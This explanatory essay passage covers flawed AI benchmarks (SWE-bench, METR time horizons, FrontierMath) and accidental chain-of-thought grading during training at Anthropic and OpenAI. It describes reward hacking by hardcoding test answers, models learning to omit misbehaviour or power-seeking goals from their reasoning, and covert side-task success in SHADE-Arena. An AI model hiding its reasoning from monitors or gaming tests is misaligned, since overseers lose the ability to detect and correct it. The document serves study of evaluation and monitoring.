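Outsiders could examine the programs in these scientific cases and publish what they found, but people accused of theft on evidence from Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, could not examine the software. Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, kept a log of known errors for its support staff. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the branch managers responsible and prosecuted hundreds of them. It did not give the log to them or the courts, so the managers had little chance of tracing a shortfall to a bug. It also resisted disclosing the log when 555 claimants, most of them current or former branch managers, later sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021,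 largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

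## 2024 to 2026: defective AI benchmarks and the scores already published

Unlike Horizon, some of the best-known AI benchmarks are open for anyone to check, yet faulty ones have stayed in wide use for a year or more. By the time someone finds a defect, developers have quoted the scores in product announcements and forecasters have fitted trends to them. The benchmark's owner can correct the test, but not the documents in which other people have published the old scores.

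### How a test produces a wrong score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of programming problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a bug report or request, along with the project's code as it stood when the report or request was made, and must write a change that solves the problem. The change must then pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check whether it works and whether it has broken anything else.

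The project's programmers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other changes that work equally well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails.

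In a problem from SymPy, a mathematics package, the original change fixed three bugs. The description given to the model covers only one, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

Some tests have the opposite fault and check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. In mathematics benchmarks, the answer key may be wrong.

A model may also have been trained on the answers, which researchers call contamination. One problem from Django, a package for building websites, could be passed only with the parameter "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that this parameter was probably added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, which it had evidently learned from Django's release notes. Test environments can also leak answers during the test, and those open to the internet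 can let a model affect real systems.

Finally, even if the grader marks every answer correctly, the published score may be wrong because of a statistical error in calculating it from the marks.

Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while contamination and lenient tests raise it. A benchmark can have all these faults at once, so it may be unclear whether its scores are too high or too low, even when each fault is well understood.

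### Which scores feed safety decisions

OpenAI considers tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous programming an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company repeated this in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. Neither announcement describes a decision based on SWE-bench alone, or one that OpenAI reconsidered after finding the errors, so the errors' effect on its safety decisions is unknown.

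METR, a nonprofit institute that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, measures the length of the programming tasks that AI models can complete. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it tends to prioritise measurements that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it adopted a newer version of SWE-bench for its public dashboard partly to "ground AI safety discussions".

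Mathematics and puzzle benchmarks are less directly related to safety. People use the scores to judge how fast AI is improving, and therefore how soon they will need safeguards, but a high score does not show that a model can do anything dangerous.

### SWE-bench Verified and its 82 faulty problems

OpenAI had already tried to repair SWE-bench in 2024, when it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three judging each one independently. OpenAI removed problems with unfair tests or vague descriptions and published 500 of the rest that August as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

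By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and a second team checked every fault the engineers reported. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

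That percentage corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. Of these problems, 49 had tests that demanded a particular implementation, 26 had tests for things the description left out, and seven had other faults. The original percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty.

The true share may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. These probably contain few tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 consistently passed their tests. But a problem whose tests accept an incomplete solution would look like an easy problem, so OpenAI's method of selecting problems to audit was likely to miss it.

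If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have only 13 or 14 sound problems left to solve, so the faulty problems could have caused most of the apparent slowdown.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems of this kind that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made the company suspect contamination. To investigate, it gave another of its models, GPT-5, the description, tests and reference solution for each problem, and 15 turns to get a second model to reproduce what it had memorized. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash this way, and each reproduced a reference solution or detailed problem text for at least some problems. Gemini produced the description and exact correction for one Django problem from its identifying number alone.

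The questioner had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaked answers and then reviewed the examples by hand. They are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to pass problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

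OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Its announcement did not include corrected scores for earlier models. It could have made a partial correction without rerunning any models if it had kept the result for each problem. For example, a model that solved 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones, would have a published score of 80%. On the other 418 problems, it would have solved 369, or 88.3%. This correction would remove the known faulty tests from the score, but not the effect of contamination on the remaining problems.

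### SWE-bench Pro and a recommendation withdrawn

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. This benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has longer and more realistic tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had tested it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, but had not yet audited its tests in the same way.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, four and a half months after making it. It had estimated that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public set were broken.

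| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks judged faulty | At least 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The two figures for Pro come from two OpenAI reviews of the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected each project, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher then made the final judgement. That review identified 200 broken tasks. The engineers, working separately, identified 249.

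The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The filter also examined models' attempts at each task, including what their failures had in common, so it could look for more than the impossible problems the Verified audit was designed to find.

Many of the broken tasks must have been possible to pass. The best reported score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% of 731 tasks is 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. The model may have passed some of these because the tests were lenient, and others by guessing a requirement that the description omitted.

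A third explanation is that models found the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro from its rankings after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Because copying may have raised scores, adding points for unfair tests is not enough to correct an 80.3% score.

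OpenAI advised developers to examine results on Pro carefully and called for experienced programmers to write new benchmarks from scratch. It did not name a replacement, which was sensible because in February it had recommended a second benchmark to the industry before auditing that benchmark's tests.

Neither benchmark has disappeared. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, still had a page for Verified in September 2026, but had rated it "Flawed". CAIS had chosen Pro for its dashboard before OpenAI's audit. It tested every model with the same agent software so that differences in setup would not affect the ranking, but all the models were still tested on the same broken tasks.

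### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

To calculate them, METR runs a model several times on each of about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

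*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* = *β*(log *h* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so for a given *h*, a flatter curve gives a shorter 80% horizon.

The program should have chosen the values of *h* and *β* that made the observed results most likely. But it subtracted a penalty of *β*² from the measure of fit, which made the fitted curves too flat. Statisticians often use penalties like this, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting random noise. METR concluded that the penalty was a mistake here, and removed its effect on 3 March 2026.

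The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Wikipedia's article *METR* kept the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time. The last row of the table is calculated from the two horizons.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% horizon | 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min | −17% |
| 80% horizon | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 10 min | +11% |
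| Steepness, *β* | 0.53 | 0.60 | +13% |

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, and a flatter curve could match those successes only if its predicted success rate fell to 50% at a longer task length. The old and new curves predict almost the same success rate for a one-hour task, 80% and 81%. They diverge on very long tasks, where there is little data to show which is right because none of METR's tasks exceeds 30 hours.

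The penalty had the opposite effect on weak models, tending to shorten their 50% horizons. This made the growth from old models to new ones look somewhat steeper than it was. Although METR used the same formula for every model, the error did not affect them all equally, so it did not cancel out of the trend.

The error was still small compared with the other uncertainties. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR employee gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which easily contains both the old and new values. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them.

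In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The program could fit a steeper curve because it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. METR treats this as a weakness of the chosen curve rather than an error. As with Westinghouse's reactor codes, a modelling choice can change the result more than an acknowledged bug.

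### Who heard about METR's correction

METR replaced its published values. Its public log entry for 3 March reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" and gives neither the size nor the direction of the change. METR also announced the correction on X and mentioned it in a single phrase in its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter. The technical note, which compares the old and new values for every model, came out 17 days after the log entry, on 20 March.

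METR had handled a larger change differently in January, when it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave the new results their own version number, and METR's tracker still offers the 1.0 series separately. The March correction kept the label 1.1, so the same model can have a "Time Horizon 1.1" figure of either 14 hours 30 minutes or 11 hours 59 minutes, depending on when someone copied it.

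This caused confusion almost immediately. In an early 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article, the text gave the old value for Claude Opus 4.6 while the table gave the new one. The table also listed METR's January figure for Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, so it apparently mixed corrected and uncorrected figures. A label such as 1.1.1 would have helped editors notice the change.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

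Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains hundreds of very hard mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate level to research level in Tier 4, the hardest. On 11 May 2026, before it had finished its correction, Epoch added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores once people had checked the flagged problems.

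The notice resembles an interim report under Part 21. For a month, readers of the page knew to be careful with the scores, although nobody yet knew the correct ones.

Epoch released the corrected benchmark on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of the problems and that 338 problems remained. The percentages here are calculated from a breakdown on the website systems-analysis.ru.

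| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| **Total** | **350** | **135** | **12** | **42%** |

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The old benchmark had therefore made models look weaker at mathematics than they were. Epoch calculated new scores for a selection of notable models and labelled the corrected benchmark "v2". Models outside that selection have only old scores, which cannot safely be compared with the new ones.

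Epoch also told its newsletter subscribers about v2, but *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described it as showing "a significant increase in AI math capabilities", without mentioning the errors in the same sentence. A reader could easily think the models had improved, when the same models scored higher because Epoch had repaired the test.

Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished to keep them out of training data, so outsiders could not check their reference answers the way Eklund's team had checked AFNI's source code. The owner of a private benchmark therefore has to do more of the checking itself. Epoch had published results for more than a year before this review.

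The ARC Prize Foundation corrected its scores sooner. It released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026. In the first version of its paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest AI score, 0.37%. After rescoring, Claude Opus 4.6 led the April revision with 0.50%. People can solve all the puzzles, so the conclusion that AI was far behind still held. Anyone who had already quoted the March ranking would have to check the paper again to learn that it had changed.

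### System cards and version numbers

Developers face the same problem with their own tests. They report results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards at release. These cards usually compare the new model with earlier ones, so changing a test can make the old published scores unsuitable for comparison.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a "previous model scores update". Restating earlier models' results there helps readers of the new card, who would otherwise compare figures that don't match. But someone who consults an older model's card to see what Anthropic knew when it released that model has no reason to check a later model's card. Putting a dated correction in both cards would help both groups of readers.

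Open evaluation programs mark changes more systematically. The lm-evaluation-harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI, runs many benchmarks and gives each a version number. In the contributors' guide, EleutherAI asks anyone who makes a change that stops new scores from being comparable with old ones to raise that number, and suggests adding the date and a short description to the benchmark's change log. The program prints the version beside the score, so two people who get different results can quickly see whether they ran the same test.

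Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, also gives each test its own version number and keeps a change log. Separate version numbers matter because a new release of the collection may change one benchmark and leave a hundred others unchanged.

The software that runs the tests can also contain errors. When CAIS started large runs of SWE-bench Pro, it found faults in Harbor, the framework it was using, and contributed fixes to its developers. Those fixes help later users, but someone comparing two results needs to know which versions of the framework and the benchmark each one used.

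These labels don't help readers of an announcement that gives only "73% on SWE-bench Pro". The change logs also rarely include an estimate of how far each published score should move. Reactor owners are required to make such an estimate for their fuel temperatures, but nobody is required to make one for an AI benchmark. Often only the company that ran the test has the individual answers needed to calculate it.

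### Keeping a flawed test or withdrawing it

The best reason to keep a flawed benchmark is that new scores can be compared with old ones. If everyone uses the same problems and scoring for three years, a change in the scores is evidence about the models. A replacement starts a new series. Researchers can run old models on the new test, but not those that companies have withdrawn and nobody can run any more.

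Errors that stay the same from one model to the next may also do little harm to a ranking, as the FrontierMath correction showed. A test that wrongly fails two models on the same problems may be good enough for a buyer choosing between them. Frozen versions of analysis codes had a similar advantage at Department of Energy sites.

The same benchmark error can affect models differently. METR's penalty lengthened the time horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Contamination favors models trained on more of the answers. Faulty problems matter little when models score 20%, but a great deal once the best models have solved nearly everything else. A benchmark may therefore measure models fairly in its first year and poorly later, even if its code doesn't change.

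Safety decisions also depend more on the score itself than on the ranking. Suppose a developer had promised to strengthen its security once a model reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved none of the 82 faulty problems and all 418 others would score 83.6%, so the promise would never take effect. The developer could still use the test to compare models reliably, but it could miss the level of ability it was worried about.

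Withdrawing the test is also risky, because the replacement may be worse. When OpenAI moved from Verified to Pro, developers went from a benchmark with at least 16% faulty problems to one with about 30%. The percentages come from different kinds of audit and may exaggerate the difference, but Pro clearly did not solve the problem of unfair tests. Withdrawing a test also does nothing about scores already published unless the owner marks them.

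A benchmark's owner can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the old results visible under their old version number, with a warning, and using only the corrected test for new decisions. If the owner runs several models on both versions, readers can see how much of a rise in scores comes from the correction. Epoch's new scores for existing models allow this comparison for FrontierMath, at least for the models Epoch selected.

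This works for wrong answers and faulty statistics, which the owner can correct, but not for contamination, because a corrected Verified would still consist of problems that models had seen in training. OpenAI was right to stop reporting new Verified scores, but it could also have published its own earlier models' results with and without the 82 faulty problems.

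## 2025 to 2026: defects in AI training code found after models were released

An error in training code is harder to undo than an error in a benchmark, which the owner can fix by correcting the test and marking a model's old answers again. By the time anyone notices a training error, the model has already learned from it. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that they had trained some of their released models with reinforcement learning in which the program or model giving the scores could see the chain of thought.

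### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten tests. It can't find a general solution, so it writes in its chain of thought that it will copy the ten expected answers into the program. Reward code that checks only the finished program gives it full marks. Training then encourages cheating, but a researcher who reads the reasoning can see what happened and repair the task.

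If the grader also sees the chain of thought and marks the attempt down for admitting to cheating, the model can earn a better score either by solving the problem honestly or by cheating without mentioning it. When the honest solution is hard to find, the model may well learn to leave the cheating out of its chain of thought, and researchers then lose that evidence of it.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), if developers do not grade a model's reasoning during training, it may contain things that training discourages in the model's answers, such as an intent to misbehave. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

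OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that this can be far more effective than watching only what the model does. OpenAI uses these monitors alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review by AI agents.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons. It claims only that Mythos Preview probably can't do long, step-by-step reasoning about a subject without the subject showing up in the text. As a check, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so its exact wording held no hidden useful information, at least in mathematics.

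The seriousness of a mistake that exposes a model's reasoning therefore depends on what the developer uses the reasoning for, much as the danger of the San Onofre dose error depended on how the operator used the program.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, lists three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought). In the earliest, training exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the scoring process, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, the evaluation institute, with clarifying the matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's safety case for Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, and METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts.

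This kind of defect is hard to catch when the policy is unclear. When no rule barred graders from seeing the reasoning, an Anthropic engineer who allowed it violated no requirement, and a reviewer would have had no rule to check the code against. Similarly, a deviation is hard to show under Part 21 when the purchase contract is vague.

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

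The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026 with two separate errors. Anthropic disclosed the smaller one in the model's system card. According to Redwood, this error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

The larger error became public on 7 April 2026, in the risk update for Mythos Preview. Reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, engineering and mathematics tasks. In some cases, the chain of thought also went to preference models, which are trained to score responses as human raters would.

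The same error affected Opus 4.6 and another released model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not give a percentage for either model and redacted some of the surrounding text to protect its intellectual property. Redwood later applied the 8% figure to all three models, which goes further than Anthropic's statement.

Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being detected. In runs with a long chain of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. A second, similar test showed no clear change.

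The rise on SHADE-Arena is hard to attribute to the error. Mythos Preview is much more capable in general than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which had the same error. For a clean comparison, Anthropic would need to train a copy of Mythos Preview with correct reward code, which would be expensive.

Anthropic reviews its training tasks before using them, checking for ways to cheat and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward. The review has caught numerous faults, but Anthropic has not measured how effective it is, and the review evidently did not prevent the reasoning from reaching the reward code in these three areas.

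### Where Anthropic recorded the errors

Three days after publishing the risk update, Anthropic clarified in the document's public changelog that a stress test of its training monitors had covered one key component, not the whole system. This useful correction narrowed a safety claim that readers might have relied on. None of that day's entries concerns the exposed reasoning, which the company had disclosed elsewhere in the document.

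Someone who looks up Opus 4.6 may still miss the larger error, because the latest changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is from 6 March, a month before Anthropic disclosed that the error had affected the model. The changelog records corrections as small as a benchmark score falling from 53.1% to 53.0% after the company caught three more cases of cheating.

The gap matters more for Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published on 10 February. The report puts the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through its own actions at "very low but not negligible". One of its four main claims is that the model would struggle to do anything very harmful under Anthropic's monitoring, because it has limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans. Two months later, the company acknowledged an error that could plausibly affect opaque reasoning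 in Mythos Preview. The same error had occurred in Opus 4.6.

The claim may well still be true. Redwood thinks that grading a model's written reasoning mostly changes how willing it is to write down thoughts it could keep unwritten, and does little to help it solve problems without writing. If so, the model would still have to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. But readers of the February report would want to know that the claim had been checked.

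### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from such pressure. The evidence was that OpenAI's models often described their intention to misbehave quite openly. Outsiders could read examples of that reasoning but couldn't see what the graders had received.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training exposes a model's chain of thought (CoT) to a grader, and used it to check earlier training runs. On 8 May 2026 the company announced that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading which affected released models". OpenAI's president shared the announcement (Brockman, 2026).

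The company published its analysis in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and RL is reinforcement learning). It had sent a draft to Redwood, whose assessment is in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The graders were language models whose scores helped to set the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

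The other affected models were several GPT-5 Instant models and the "mini" models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news summary on the community site Skool. The summary describes the exposed share as relatively small for each model and GPT-5.5 as unaffected.

Comparing OpenAI's 1.5% with Anthropic's 8% reveals little about which model changed more, because a small share of a very long training run can contain more exposed attempts than a large share of a short one. Neither company has published the length of its runs. The effect also depends on how the grader used the reasoning. A program that checks a number against an answer key might receive the whole chain of thought and ignore it, while a language model judging quality could easily give a different score because of it.

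### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have made the models' chains of thought much less useful to a monitor. It first compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions. Seeing the chain of thought therefore had no obvious effect on the rewards.

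The company also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI has released code for the metric behind this score, g-mean², which in its standard form is the share of bad cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good cases. The company also released many of the tests but held back those that use private or restricted data, so outsiders can repeat only part of the measurement.

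OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, which had no effect on the monitorability score. This is the best kind of evidence available because it compares two versions of the same model. OpenAI did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, the company deliberately graded chains of thought in several experiments to see how much grading it would take to change them. The amounts it tried did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one experiment exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had.

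### What the evidence cannot exclude

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The reviewer also estimated about a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to leave worrying things, such as a goal of gaining power, out of their reasoning.

That possibility remains because both of OpenAI's main measurements could miss a rare effect. The grader comparison is limited by how often graders disagree for other reasons. If two graders with different instructions already disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

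Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentions that it wants power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those attempts. Over the course of training, the model might learn to stop mentioning this goal. Its reasoning on everything else would stay the same, and so would the monitorability score. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

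In its review, Redwood overstates the frequency of the attempts in this example by a factor of ten. It multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 15 in 100,000, but the product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.5 in 100,000. Out of ten million training attempts, the affected grader would score 150,000, and 150 of those would contain the remark.

The printed figure would be right if the remark appeared in 1% of the exposed attempts. Redwood uses 1% in a footnote, where it guesses that the whole training run might have contained ten trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. On that assumption, up to 1.5 billion tokens could have been affected. With 0.1%, the figure is up to 150 million. The slip makes the example look ten times more common than it is, but it does not affect Redwood's main point that a tiny fraction of an enormous training run may still be larger than most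 experiments on this effect.

Only OpenAI can make that comparison properly, because it keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's experiments partly answer the concern, and Redwood found them compelling for the properties they tested. But a model might learn to drop a rare, heavily penalised remark much faster or slower than it learns to sound more confident, so Redwood suggested testing that kind of remark directly. To show much more precisely how strong the pressure was, it also suggested that OpenAI publish the average change in reward caused by seeing the reasoning, as a fraction of the normal variation in reward.

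How convincing readers find the evidence also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. Before publishing the post, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood considered the post very reasonable if the remaining gaps had innocent explanations, but it would not be convincing at all if OpenAI had selected only the favourable results.

Even in the invented case, a monitor might work. A model that had learned not to talk about its goals could still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, because it would need to reason through the steps. It would be harder to detect bad goals before then. Researchers looking for them would find no sign of them in the model's reasoning and might conclude that it had none.

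### How large a sample an audit needs

Redwood thinks Anthropic could have caught its larger error with little effort by having someone read exactly what the reward code received in 100 randomly chosen attempts. If a fault affects 8% of attempts, the chance that none of 100 randomly chosen attempts would contain it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%.

| Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
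|---|---:|---:|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (smaller Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

The same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller error in Opus 4.6. The last row slightly overstates the chance of detecting that error, because it affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight, which requires someone to have told them to look for exposed reasoning. Redwood suspects that miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem at Anthropic. The calculation also assumes that the samples come from the whole of training, but before a model's first production run, developers may not have a representative sample of tasks.

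Sampling the right stage of training makes rare faults easier to find. If all the faulty attempts in the last row fell within the final 1% of training, they would make up 1% of that stage, and 100 samples from it would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Redwood recommends giving extra attention to the stages that influence the model most, which may include the end.

Automated checks can cover far more attempts. One method is to change only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and score it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader must be receiving the chain of thought. This check can also show how strongly the reasoning affects the score, but it would miss a grader that receives the reasoning without using it.

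Redwood guesses that finding the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken about two working weeks. It calls these estimates wild speculation, since it doesn't know how Anthropic organises the work. It also guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking for this error across all of them. If so, the benefit of a check before Mythos Preview's training would have far outweighed the effort.

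OpenAI has chosen automation. Besides scanning old runs, OpenAI (2026) promised to improve real-time detection, add safeguards against accidental grading, stress-test monitorability, and make its internal guidance and checks clearer.

### Why a patch does not repair the model

An engineer can hide the chain of thought from the grader, perhaps by changing a few lines of code, but this helps only models trained afterward. The current model's parameters, often billions of numbers, already reflect the faulty training, and no record shows which adjustments the exposed reasoning caused. The developer therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a known amount, the way Westinghouse could subtract 12 °F from a calculated temperature.

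The most direct remedy is to retrain from a copy of the model saved before the faulty stage. This may be very expensive for a large model, and the new version will need its own safety tests. The developer can instead keep the model and try to measure the error's effects, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Even replacing the model may not remove the effect, because developers use old models to help train new ones. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, and earlier models may have written many of them. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still older ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could inherit a habit of leaving things out even if every reward program since then had been correct.

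Anthropic also acknowledges that it chose some of these transcripts with filters that could read the chain of thought. Filtering examples can have a similar effect to rewarding attempts. If a filter removes examples with alarming reasoning, the next model learns from transcripts that rarely contain it.

Redwood believes that inheritance and spillover may each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. In spillover, a model that learns to make its answers look good starts to write its reasoning the same way, even though no grader sees the reasoning. Redwood therefore thinks developers and campaigners would be mistaken to focus on accidental grading alone. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, but he does not think accidental grading is the main reason.

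This weakens the assurance that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. Even if no grader had access to its reasoning during training, it could still have learned the affected models' behavior if any of its training examples came from those models.

### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless case illustrates this kind of inheritance. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. The rise did not look alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

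OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which included an instruction to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The company used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare training attempts at the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the versions with goblins or gremlins. The reward code may have run as its programmers intended. The fault was that it gave points for playful metaphors and nobody had noticed which ones scored highest.

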